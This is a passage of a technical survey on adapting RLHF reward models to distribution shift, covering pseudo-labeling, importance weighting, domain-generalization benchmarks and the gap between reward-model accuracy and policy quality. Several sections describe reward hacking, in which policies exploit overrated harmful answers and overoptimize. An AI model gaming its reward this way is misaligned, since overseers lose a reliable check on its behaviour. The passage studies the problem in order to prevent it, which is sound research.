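A second version of RLP, which creates no labels, trains the reward model to give similar internal representations to two answers to the same instruction. The theory is that what the answers share is relevant and the rest is superficial, but a reward model's purpose is to distinguish such answers. This version did slightly worse than the one with synthetic pairs.

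Lang and colleagues nevertheless reported better policies. On AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 instructions, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% with PPO to 50.2% with synthetic pairs. With human labels and human judges, it rose from 55.1% to 57.4%.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, later used the synthetic-pair version of RLP as a baseline for its own method, OCRM. On the main summarization task, RLP won 57.1% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points over three runs, while PPO won 62.9% with a standard deviation of 2.7. The standard error of RLP's average is about 5.6 points, so RLP may not be worse than PPO, but its results varied much more. In single runs with other models and tasks, RLP beat PPO once (23.6% against 21.3%) and lost twice, by 5 and 8 points. Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version of RLP because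 they found no public code, and trained it on 200,000 responses, compared with 300,000 for PPO. These differences may have hurt RLP, but the results give little reason to expect a reliable gain from it.

### A stronger model's answers as labels

Another way to avoid copying a reward model's errors is to get the labels from a stronger model. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared this approach with simpler adaptation strategies on three transfers: from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime to violence in safety training. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with PPO, GRPO, DPO and two methods related to DPO (KTO and ORPO). They also tested supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which only imitates example responses.

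Karouzos and colleagues had a larger teacher model answer each target prompt. Their pseudo-labels always mark the teacher's answer as better than the dataset's original answer, without a model comparing the two. The researchers also applied this rule to source prompts, to separate the effect of the teacher's quality from the benefit of target data. The table gives win rates on news summaries for Llama 3.1 8B, with a language model as the judge.

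| Training method | Original source data | Teacher's answers to source prompts | Teacher's answers to target prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.1% | 44.2% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 58.1% | 62.9% | 78.5% |

Most of the gain required target prompts. Without the teacher, fine-tuning on a mixture of source and target examples raised the SFT win rate to 57.3%. The choice of strategy generally mattered more than the training method. On the cooking questions, where the shift was small, pseudo-labels raised the Llama model's win rate from about 60% to between 72% and 76%.

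The preferences seem to contribute little to the summarization result. SFT, which uses only the teacher's answers, did better than DPO and slightly better than KTO and ORPO. The policy may therefore gain mainly by imitating the teacher, which doesn't require a better reward. The judge also compared each summary with the dataset's original one, the same kind of text that the pseudo-labels marked as worse, so the test favors this labeling rule.

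The safety transfer gives more direct evidence about reward models. When GRPO used a reward model trained on the source labels, 39.5% of the Llama policy's responses to prompts about violence passed an automatic safety check. With a reward model trained on pseudo-labels, 95.6% passed. However, the check can't detect unnecessary refusals, so a policy that refused every request would also pass.

Pseudo-labeling also made the policies repetitive. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured semantic diversity as one minus the average similarity of the summaries' embeddings. Diversity was 0.46 after SFT and 0.24 after DPO, both on source data, but only 0.07 to 0.08 when DPO, KTO or ORPO used pseudo-labels. It was higher with PPO (0.22) and GRPO (0.25), perhaps because they train on the policy's own responses.

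Summaries of unrelated articles also began to follow one template, with an opening such as "The article discusses". It appeared in about 10% of the adapted policy's summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's, but in only 0.2% of those written by people or by the source-trained policy. Training on a tenth of the pseudo-labeled data produced nearly the same win rates as training on the full set, which also suggests that the policy was learning a style, since that doesn't take many examples. A win rate can't reveal the repetition, because the judge evaluates one summary at a time.

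### Learning to write responses before judging them

Unlabeled data can also help without pseudo-labels. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) first trains a language model to write two different responses to each prompt, using response pairs with the preferences removed, and then fine-tunes it on labeled pairs to state which response is better. The first stage uses no preferences, so it can't reinforce wrong ones. It only teaches the model what responses to such prompts look like and how they vary. The text-generation loss described earlier has a similar purpose, but it needs labels to pick out the preferred responses.

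The second stage uses label smoothing, which treats each label as only 90% certain. The loss is then lowest when the preferred response scores ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher than the other, and larger leads increase it. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench was 80.0% with labeled training alone, 80.7% with label smoothing added and 85.1% with both stages.

To test whether the unlabeled data must resemble the target, Wang and colleagues adapted reward models to summarization with 5,000 labeled pairs, varying only the 100,000 unlabeled pairs in the first stage:

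| Unlabeled data | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Unlabeled data that contained no summaries gave a gain of 10.9 points, compared with 18.2 for matched data. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training on pairs of responses in general, and adaptation to the target accounts for at most the other 7.3 points. GRAM still needs target labels, though far fewer. In another test, it reached 75.6% accuracy with 3,000 labeled summary pairs, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on 92,000.

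*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. Its score for a response is the average rating under these probabilities. Some training responses also have a quality level, and the loss pushes their probability toward ratings 1 to 3 for bad, 4 to 6 for normal and 7 to 9 for good. These levels give the scores an absolute meaning, so scores can be compared across prompts, but someone has to supply the levels.

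A role-play test compared training on 31,000 role-play examples with quality levels to training on those examples plus an equal amount of general data. Adding the general data raised the overall score from 64.3% to 68.1% for the basic model and from 65.4% to 70.2% for the version trained on quality levels. The general data, which the paper calls unlabeled, lacked only quality levels and still had preference labels. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model also improved, from 63.5% to 66.3%, so extra labeled comparisons alone would account for more than half of the larger gain. The experiment shows a benefit from mixing two kinds of labels but provides little evidence about targets with no labels.

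### Widening the score gaps on new responses

A policy in training produces a new target after every update. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, noticed that as training continues, a fixed reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt. Their method, which they presented again in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (2025), tries to restore the differences without new labels. Each training step has four parts:

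1. Sample several responses per prompt from the current policy and compute the average of σ(|rᵢ − rⱼ|) over all pairs, where rᵢ and rⱼ are their scores.
2. Move a temporary copy of the reward model's parameters in the direction that increases this average.
3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary preference loss on the original labeled pairs, using the temporary parameters.
4. Apply that gradient to the original parameters and discard the copy.

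To a first approximation, this favors parameters for which fitting the human labels also widens the score gaps on the new responses. But the formula in step 1 doesn't include which response is better. If two responses score 0.2 and 0, the temporary step pushes the scores further apart even if the second response is better. The method therefore resembles pseudo-labeling without a confidence threshold, where the human labels are the only check on whether the scores move in the right direction.

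Dou and colleagues retrained the reward model and the policy for several rounds, using Llama 2 7B. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy to its starting point on 100 test prompts. The remaining comparisons were ties or losses.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 64% | – |
| Helpfulness | 39% | 62% | 73% | 67% | – |
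| Summaries | 51% | 55% | 67% | 78% | 72% |

Performance on every task improved for several rounds and then declined in the last one, and human judges found the same pattern. In the fourth round of dialogue training, the learned reward kept rising while quality fell, so MetaRM delayed overoptimization at best. Dou and colleagues relied on GPT-4 or people to decide when to stop. The best rounds beat ordinary PPO, with 54% wins and 15% losses on harmlessness, but the researchers did not test the same rounds with an ordinarily retrained reward model. MetaRM and ordinary training were equally accurate on held-out source pairs. The published tests on the policy's new responses measured only how far apart the scores were, not whether they ranked the responses correctly.

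### Feeding the policy's hidden states to the reward model

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model the hidden states from the policy's last layer for each response. An attention module selects information from these states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the text, and the weight on this information grows during training. R2M uses hidden states because, in deep layers, they were more similar between responses with the same preference label than between responses with different labels.

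After each policy update, R2M also trains the attention module and the output layer, leaving the rest of the reward model frozen. For each prompt, it labels the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. A second loss term sharpens the differences among all the scores for the prompt. The preference labels are again pseudo-labels, so the hidden states are the only new source of information.

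The table compares R2M with versions that each lack one ingredient. All are trained with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. The dialogue column gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B, and the summary column gives win rates for Pythia 2.8B.

| Reward model | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
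| Pseudo-labels, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states, no reward-model training | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Pseudo-labels alone improved dialogue slightly but made summaries worse, which is consistent with RLP's mixed results. Adding the hidden states improved both tasks, but only if the reward model learned to use them. Replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the dialogue win rate to 25.4%, below the fixed model's, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the gain.

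R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. This is surprising for training without new labels, and it suggests that the hidden states contain information about preferences. But the test used the dataset's own responses, so it doesn't measure accuracy on what the trained policies write. Huang and colleagues also cite R2M's higher reward curves as a sign of better training. These are much weaker evidence, because R2M changes the scores themselves, and the same text can receive a different reward when a different policy processes it.

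## Large comparisons of reweighting and adaptation in deep networks

The broader deep learning literature includes much larger comparisons than the reward-model studies above, some covering thousands of networks trained under the same rules. Most test image and text classifiers, which differ from reward models in ways that affect how far the results carry over.

### How the effect of weights fades

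Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 photographs. They counted mistakes on one class up to 256 times as heavily as mistakes on the other, and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes over the data. At first the weights worked as expected, and the network labeled more images as the class that counted more. Long after it had fitted every training label, the difference faded. By the end, the share of test images labeled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine starting points, which removes some randomness.)

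Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, preserved some of the importance weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Deleting examples of one class had a lasting effect, but down-weighting them did not.

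The density ratio determines how large the correction should be, but in a deep network the correction's actual size also depends on the stopping time and the strength of the penalty. Developers have to choose both, and Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to choose either.

### The maximum-margin limit

The cause is the shape of the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. For large z the loss is close to e^(−z), so a weight w gives

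w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

A weight of 36, the ratio between the two weights in the earlier example of 100 pairs, therefore has the same effect as reducing z by ln 36, or 3.6. That reduction matters a lot when z is about 4 but hardly matters when z is 400. A network that fits every label can always lower its loss by scaling up its outputs, so z keeps growing.

The Bradley-Terry loss is the same function, with z as the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. Suppose a reward model has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, one for each of two features. In one training pair the preferred response has one more unit of the first feature, and in another it has one more unit of the second, so the two leads are θ₁ and θ₂. After a training time t (the number of steps times their size), gradient descent gives approximately

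θ₁ = ln(w₁ · t) and θ₂ = ln(w₂ · t)

With weights of 36 and 1, θ₁ stays 3.6 above θ₂ while both grow, so their ratio approaches 1. Suppose that in a new pair, response a has one more unit of the first feature than response b but 1.5 fewer of the second. Its score then exceeds b's by 3.6 − 0.5 · ln t. The model ranks a first until t reaches about 1,300. From then on it ranks b first, as it would have with equal weights. If the larger weight is 256 instead of 36, the reversal comes at a t of about 65,500, which fits Byrd and Lipton's observation that the effects of extreme weights take longer to fade.

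In the limit, the parameters point in the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest lead in the training data as large as possible for parameters of a given overall size. Counting a pair 36 times doesn't change which lead is smallest, so the weights don't affect this direction. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives the formal theory, which covers nonlinear networks that can separate the training data.

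Before that limit, weights change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, a tenfold imbalance makes distinctions between rare classes take about three times as long to learn. Suitable weights remove this delay, and training ends at the same solution with or without them.

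### Losses that keep the weights

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute the failure of importance weighting to the exponential tail of the loss, not to the size of the network. They propose a loss whose tail falls as a power of z, such as 1/z. With a 1/z tail, θ₁ and θ₂ in the two-parameter example grow as the cube roots of w₁ · t and w₂ · t, so θ₁ stays 3.3 times as large as θ₂ and the model prefers a however long training lasts.

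Because of the cube root, their theory requires a weight of about 1,000 on the rare class, rather than 10, to correct a tenfold class imbalance. Under their assumptions, the error with such weights falls to zero as the data grow, while the error of a maximum-margin classifier can stay at one eighth or higher.

Wang and colleagues tested the loss on an unbalanced set of cat and dog images and on photographs of faces, with ten random starting points per setting. Among networks trained until they fitted every label, it beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 points of accuracy. Early stopping improved accuracy with both losses, and the new loss then had a statistically significant advantage only on the cat and dog images. A competing method for unbalanced data reached 58.6% accuracy when they searched the settings its inventors had published. A wider search raised its accuracy by 10 points, to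 2 points above that of the new loss.

None of these studies tested the power-law loss on a reward model. Policy training relies on the size of score gaps, which the Bradley-Terry loss ties to the probability of being preferred. With a power-law loss, the gaps no longer correspond to that probability, so developers would have to recalibrate the scores.

A simpler way to keep the effect of the weights is to train so few parameters that the model can't fit every label. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting when only a network's last layer is retrained. A linear reward layer with 2,048 parameters can't rank 100,000 noisy pairs perfectly, so its solution would always depend on the weights. Training so few parameters also lowers accuracy, as Yang and colleagues found with frozen features.

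### Ordinary training in DomainBed

Even weights that take effect may not improve accuracy. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study in which reweighting did no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. That study attributed earlier successes to poorly tuned baselines.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had reached a similar conclusion about methods that learn from several labeled domains and are then tested on an unseen one. Their test suite, DomainBed, covered nine methods and seven image datasets. They trained each method with 20 random hyperparameter settings for every held-out domain and repeated the whole study three times, for a total of 45,900 networks. Ordinary training pooled the labeled domains and minimized the average loss. CORAL matches the means and covariances of features across domains, and group DRO raises the weight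 of domains with larger errors. The table gives accuracy on the unseen domain when hyperparameters were chosen using labels from the training domains or from the unseen domain itself.

| Method | All datasets, training labels | All datasets, target labels | Colored MNIST, training labels | Colored MNIST, target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
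| DANN | 66.4% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strong results of ordinary training to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, and they expect that some rival methods might also improve with the same care.

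The earlier example of errors and response length used the proportions of the Colored MNIST dataset. IRM was designed for this problem and gained 12 points on that dataset, but only when researchers used target labels to choose its settings. On the other six datasets, it trailed ordinary training by 1.8 points even with settings chosen this way. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) adds that test data can influence results even when researchers don't use target labels to choose the final settings, if they already used them to decide which settings to search.

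### Unlabeled target data in WILDS 2.0

DomainBed's methods train without any data from the target domain. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested whether unlabeled data help under realistic shifts, such as a new hospital or a new camera. They added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight datasets and ran more than 600 experiments. They chose hyperparameters using labeled data from domains separate from both the source and the target. They took unlabeled examples from the target domain where possible, but none were available for the animal photographs and online comments, so they used additional domains for those two datasets.

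| Task (measure) | Ordinary training | DANN | Pseudo-labels | Best use of unlabeled data | True labels for the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors, new hospital (accuracy) | 82.0 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 91.4 | not available |
| Land use, later years (worst region) | 34.8 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| Animals, new cameras (F1 score) | 32.2 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 44.0 |
| Molecules, new structures (precision) | 28.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 27.5 | not available |
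| Toxic comments (worst group) | 66.6 | not tested | 66.9 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| Reviews (10th-percentile reviewer) | 54.2 | 53.3 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 56.4 |

Unlabeled data clearly helped on only two tasks, tumors and land use. The successful methods were self-supervised pretraining, which learns features without any labels, and Noisy Student, which fully trains one model, then uses it to label data for the next. Both depend heavily on image augmentation. On tumors, augmentation alone raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 70.8% to 82.0%, a larger gain than unlabeled data added afterward.

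On a popular benchmark that goes from photographs to sketches, every method except CORAL beat ordinary training, so the implementations weren't the reason the methods did poorly on realistic shifts. Success on such artificial shifts was therefore a poor predictor of success on realistic ones.

The two text tasks are the closest to a language reward model, and no method made a clear difference on either. But there was little to gain, because even true labels for the same examples added only 2 to 3 points. Both tasks measure accuracy on small groups within a familiar kind of text, and Sagawa and colleagues note that ordinary training can do badly on such groups even with plenty of labels. Transfers to a new kind of text, such as from posts to news articles, leave more room for improvement.

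### Newer comparisons and larger pretrained models

More recent results are less uniform. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the DomainBed comparison on video, sound, text and machine vibrations, training 7,402 networks. They describe the advantage of specialized methods as marginal, but their results are more favorable. On electric motor faults, the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%. On kitchen activities with video and sound, the scores were 64.9% and 59.8%. An adversarial method with gradient reversal beat ordinary training in all ten averages across tasks and input types, by 0.5 to 4.1 points.

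It is hard to know which method to use. The method that did best on kitchen activities did worse than ordinary training on motor faults, and the best method on sentiment analysis gained only one point. Most of these networks also started from modest pretrained models or were trained from scratch.

Ordinary training is much harder to improve on when pretraining is stronger. In DomainBed, ordinary training scored 85.7% on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% for a plain linear classifier on features from a large version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. The best specialized method scored the same. Giving the classifier each example's domain added 1.4 points with a small DINOv2 image model and 0.2 with a large one.

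In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) ran the most informative test of adaptation with a large pretrained model. They trained the large DINOv2 model to label every pixel in street scenes. The adaptation method used pseudo-labels from a slowly updated copy of the model and penalized moving away from the pretrained features. Scores are the average percentage overlap between predicted and true regions.

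| Labeled source data | Source only | With unlabeled target images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video game | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| Three synthetic datasets | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| One real dataset | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
| Three real datasets | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Adding two more synthetic datasets helped about as much as adaptation did, and adding more unlabeled target images made no consistent difference. For a model trained on the three synthetic datasets, just 186 labeled target images raised the score by 3.3 points, compared with 1.8 for adaptation. Using both the labels and adaptation brought the score to 85.1, the same as training on all the target labels.

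Adaptation did partly protect against a poor choice of source data. When Englert and colleagues replaced one of the three synthetic datasets with another, the source-only score fell by 3.8 points and the adapted score by only 0.7.

If reward models follow the same pattern, DIAL's gains may be close to the best case, because DIAL started from a small model and a single labeled source. That setup resembles the first row of the table, while a large language model trained on varied preference data is closer to the last row.

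Pretraining also has limits. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how well CLIP matched each test image to its correct label before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to perfect on the best-matched images and close to zero on the worst. Every method they tested, including the most recent, struggled on the poorly matched images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes CLIP models trained only on photographs or only on renditions such as drawings. Their ability to generalize dropped to about the level of much older models, so a good part of CLIP's robustness comes from having already seen the supposedly new domains.

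*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that simply applying invariance methods to CLIP can make it forget what it learned in pretraining. The paper's method, which keeps information about the domain but separates it from the classification, helped most on the least familiar targets.

### From classifiers to rewards

The fading of weights matters less for reward models because their training is usually brief. Practitioners typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, whereas the effect of extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle in Byrd and Lipton's experiment. A reward model that stops training when its scores for two responses typically differ by two points is far from the maximum-margin limit, and a weight of 36 could still reverse many of its rankings. OCRM's weights were weak because they had been extremely flattened, not because they faded during training.

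Weights that affect training can also harm results. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) describes learned weights for fine-tuning language models. These weights measure how useful each example is for the target and are not density ratios. They made results worse when computed from raw gradients, but improved them once the method accounted for how the optimizer scales its steps.

Byrd and Lipton also weighted examples by class. Preference data has no direct counterpart to these classes, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Weighting kinds of prompts or responses can change a reward model's rankings only by changing which features the model relies on.

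Noisy preferences complicate the comparison. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of their training labels, and the effect of the weights still faded because the network memorized the errors. Annotators disagree far more often than that. Brief training prevents most memorization, but it also lets the weights keep their effect, so a mislabeled pair with a large weight can seriously harm the model. Noise in the test labels also makes improvements look smaller. If a random 25% of test labels are wrong, a true gain of 4 points in accuracy is measured as 2 points, and detecting it takes about four times as many test pairs.

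The benchmarks also use a fixed target distribution. A new hospital's slides don't change in response to the tumor detector, but a policy shifts toward whatever its reward model overrates. Adaptation was unnecessary for street scenes because the varied source datasets together covered the target. No dataset collected in advance is guaranteed to cover the responses a policy will eventually produce, and these may resemble the poorly matched images on which every method performed badly.

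Average accuracy counts every input equally, while an optimizer favors the inputs with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model overrates 1% of a policy's responses so badly that they outscore every good one. Best-of-100 sampling then picks a bad response 63% of the time. Halving the share of overrated responses reduces this to 39%. That change affects only one response in 200, so it would be hard to detect in DomainBed. Conversely, a method could gain five points of average accuracy on ordinary responses and leave the 63% unchanged.

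## Judging an adapted reward model by the policy it produces

Most studies of adaptation measure label accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. DIAL's gains, for example, are nearly all in label accuracy. But developers train a reward model to get a better policy, and the more accurate of two reward models can produce a much worse policy.

### A worked example

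Suppose the reference policy gives good answers half of the time, bad answers 49% of the time and exploits 1% of the time. An exploit is a harmful answer that a reward model may overrate. Two reward models score the answers as follows:

| Answer | Share | True value | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (four in five) | 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good (one in five) | 10% | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Bad | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
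| Exploit | 1% | −1 | 3 | −1 |

Model 1 makes mistakes only when a pair contains an exploit, so it correctly orders 96% of the pairs whose true values differ. Model 2 ranks a fifth of the good answers below every bad one and correctly orders only 81% of those pairs.

With a KL coefficient of 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(2r) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Under model 1, good answers get a total weight of 0.50 · e² = 3.69, bad answers 0.49 and exploits 0.01 · e⁶ = 4.03. Exploits therefore rise from 1% to 49% of all answers, and the policy's average true value falls from 0.49 to −0.04. The policy produced by model 2 has an average true value of 0.86.

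New labels on each policy's own answers would reveal the difference. Model 1 correctly orders 10% of the pairs from the policy it trained, and model 2 correctly orders 98% of those from its own.

The ranking of the two models also depends on how hard the policy optimizes. With best-of-n selection, the average true value of the chosen answer is:

| Answers per prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
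| 2 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 100 | −0.27 | 1.00 |

The more accurate model is better at choosing between two answers, which is the task that label accuracy measures. It is no longer better with four answers, and with 100 it does worse than choosing at random.

### Small errors and large losses

The two models have almost the same root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers, 0.40 for model 1 and 0.38 for model 2. The bound of Tang and colleagues multiplies this error by C, the square root of the average squared density ratio. C is 4.95 for model 1's policy and 1.35 for model 2's, so the learned average reward could be wrong by up to 1.98 for model 1 and 0.51 for model 2. The actual errors are 1.96 for model 1 and 0.02 for model 2. Model 1 almost reaches its limit because it overrates the answers that become common. Model 2 underrates some good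 answers, and training makes these rarer, so its errors have less effect on the average.

The danger remains even if the training error is lower. Suppose exploits occur once in a million answers and model 1 scores them 7.6 instead of 3. Their weight is still about 4 and the policy is still worth about −0.04, but the root-mean-square error is now below 0.01 and accuracy is above 99.99%. A test set of ordinary size would almost certainly contain no exploits. This happens because an answer's effect on the policy grows exponentially with its score, while its effect on the squared error grows only quadratically. Higuchi and colleagues make the same point when they judge a reward by the policy's value instead of the reward's prediction error.

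Bounded scores limit how much the optimal policy can raise the probability of an exploit. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the policy can multiply an answer's reference probability by at most exp(1/β). For β = 0.5 this limit is 7.4, so an exploit with a reference probability of one in a million would remain extremely rare. For β = 0.05 the limit is about 485 million, which is too high to guarantee that.

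### Accurate models that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still barely improve the policy. If it scores good answers 0.01, bad ones 0 and exploits −0.01, the policy in the example improves only from 0.490 to 0.495. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this case. Rescaling helps less if the model gives the policy's usual answers nearly the same score but gives much lower scores to nonsense the policy never writes.

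*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this problem through reward variance, the variance of the scores across a policy's answers to the same prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. A thousandfold lower variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold, regardless of the reward model's accuracy. This minimum applies to raising the true reward as well as the learned one. Because the variance depends on the policy, the same reward model may improve some policies much more slowly than others. The proofs assume exact gradients, which practical training estimates from samples.

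To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with several reward models, using an existing reward model as the gold reward. They varied how many of the training prompts had labeled answers from the initial policy; the rest had answers from other models. They also created a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the gold scores without changing their order.

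| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts with the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half with the policy's answers | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None with the policy's answers | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models. In the first two epochs, training on one learned reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which Razin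 and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so they partly reflect the experiment's design.

Reward model accuracy mattered more in longer training. With the learned reward models, the gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. The more accurate models typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence. Reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimization, which is a good reason to adapt reward models to the target.

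These results also suggest that a paraphrase penalty or a domain-adversarial loss may reduce the score differences between a policy's answers, which would slow training even if the ranking improved. MetaRM, which widens these differences, could speed up both the policy's improvement and its overoptimization.

### How well benchmarks predict policies

In early studies, a reward model's higher benchmark score was weak evidence that it would produce a better policy. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that improved reward models led to surprisingly small gains in policies trained with PPO. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that higher accuracy generally went with better policies, but that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different ones. The relationship was stronger for best-of-n selection than for PPO.

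Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, provide the best evidence in favor of accuracy. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 16,038 human choices between chatbot responses. They used nine reward models to label answers for DPO, then collected 12,190 blind votes on the resulting policies. Accuracy on the human choices was the best predictor of the votes, with a correlation of 0.77, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. The choice of reward model mattered, since four of the nine policies did no better than the untrained model.

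A correlation of 0.77 across nine models is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it was the highest among many candidate measures. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, which gives the policy fewer chances to find exploits than PPO does. They also found that a reward model's score in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average score, with a correlation of 0.80. This fits the idea that a policy exploits a reward model's weakest areas.

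In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared selection and training directly. In most of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection. They also trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models, starting from a policy that scored 54.1 on their downstream tasks. "Matched" reward models in the table started from the same model family as the policy, and their training data included prompts from the same distribution as the PPO prompts.

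| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, decent to good | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Mismatched | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at selection, but PPO with it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Without the three poor models, the benchmark score correlates at 0.66 with best-of-16 performance and at −0.72 with PPO performance. The negative correlation comes mainly from the mismatched models. Among the nine matched models, benchmark scores varied by 19 points with almost no effect on the policy.

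Malik and colleagues don't establish why the mismatch hurts, although they found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model. They also report the best intermediate checkpoint of each PPO run, which hides any later decline. Adaptation to a changing policy is meant to prevent that decline.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the reasons behind a reward model's choices matter. It studied reward models that write an explanation before choosing a response. Two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, even though the learned reward rose steadily in both cases. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had an unsound explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

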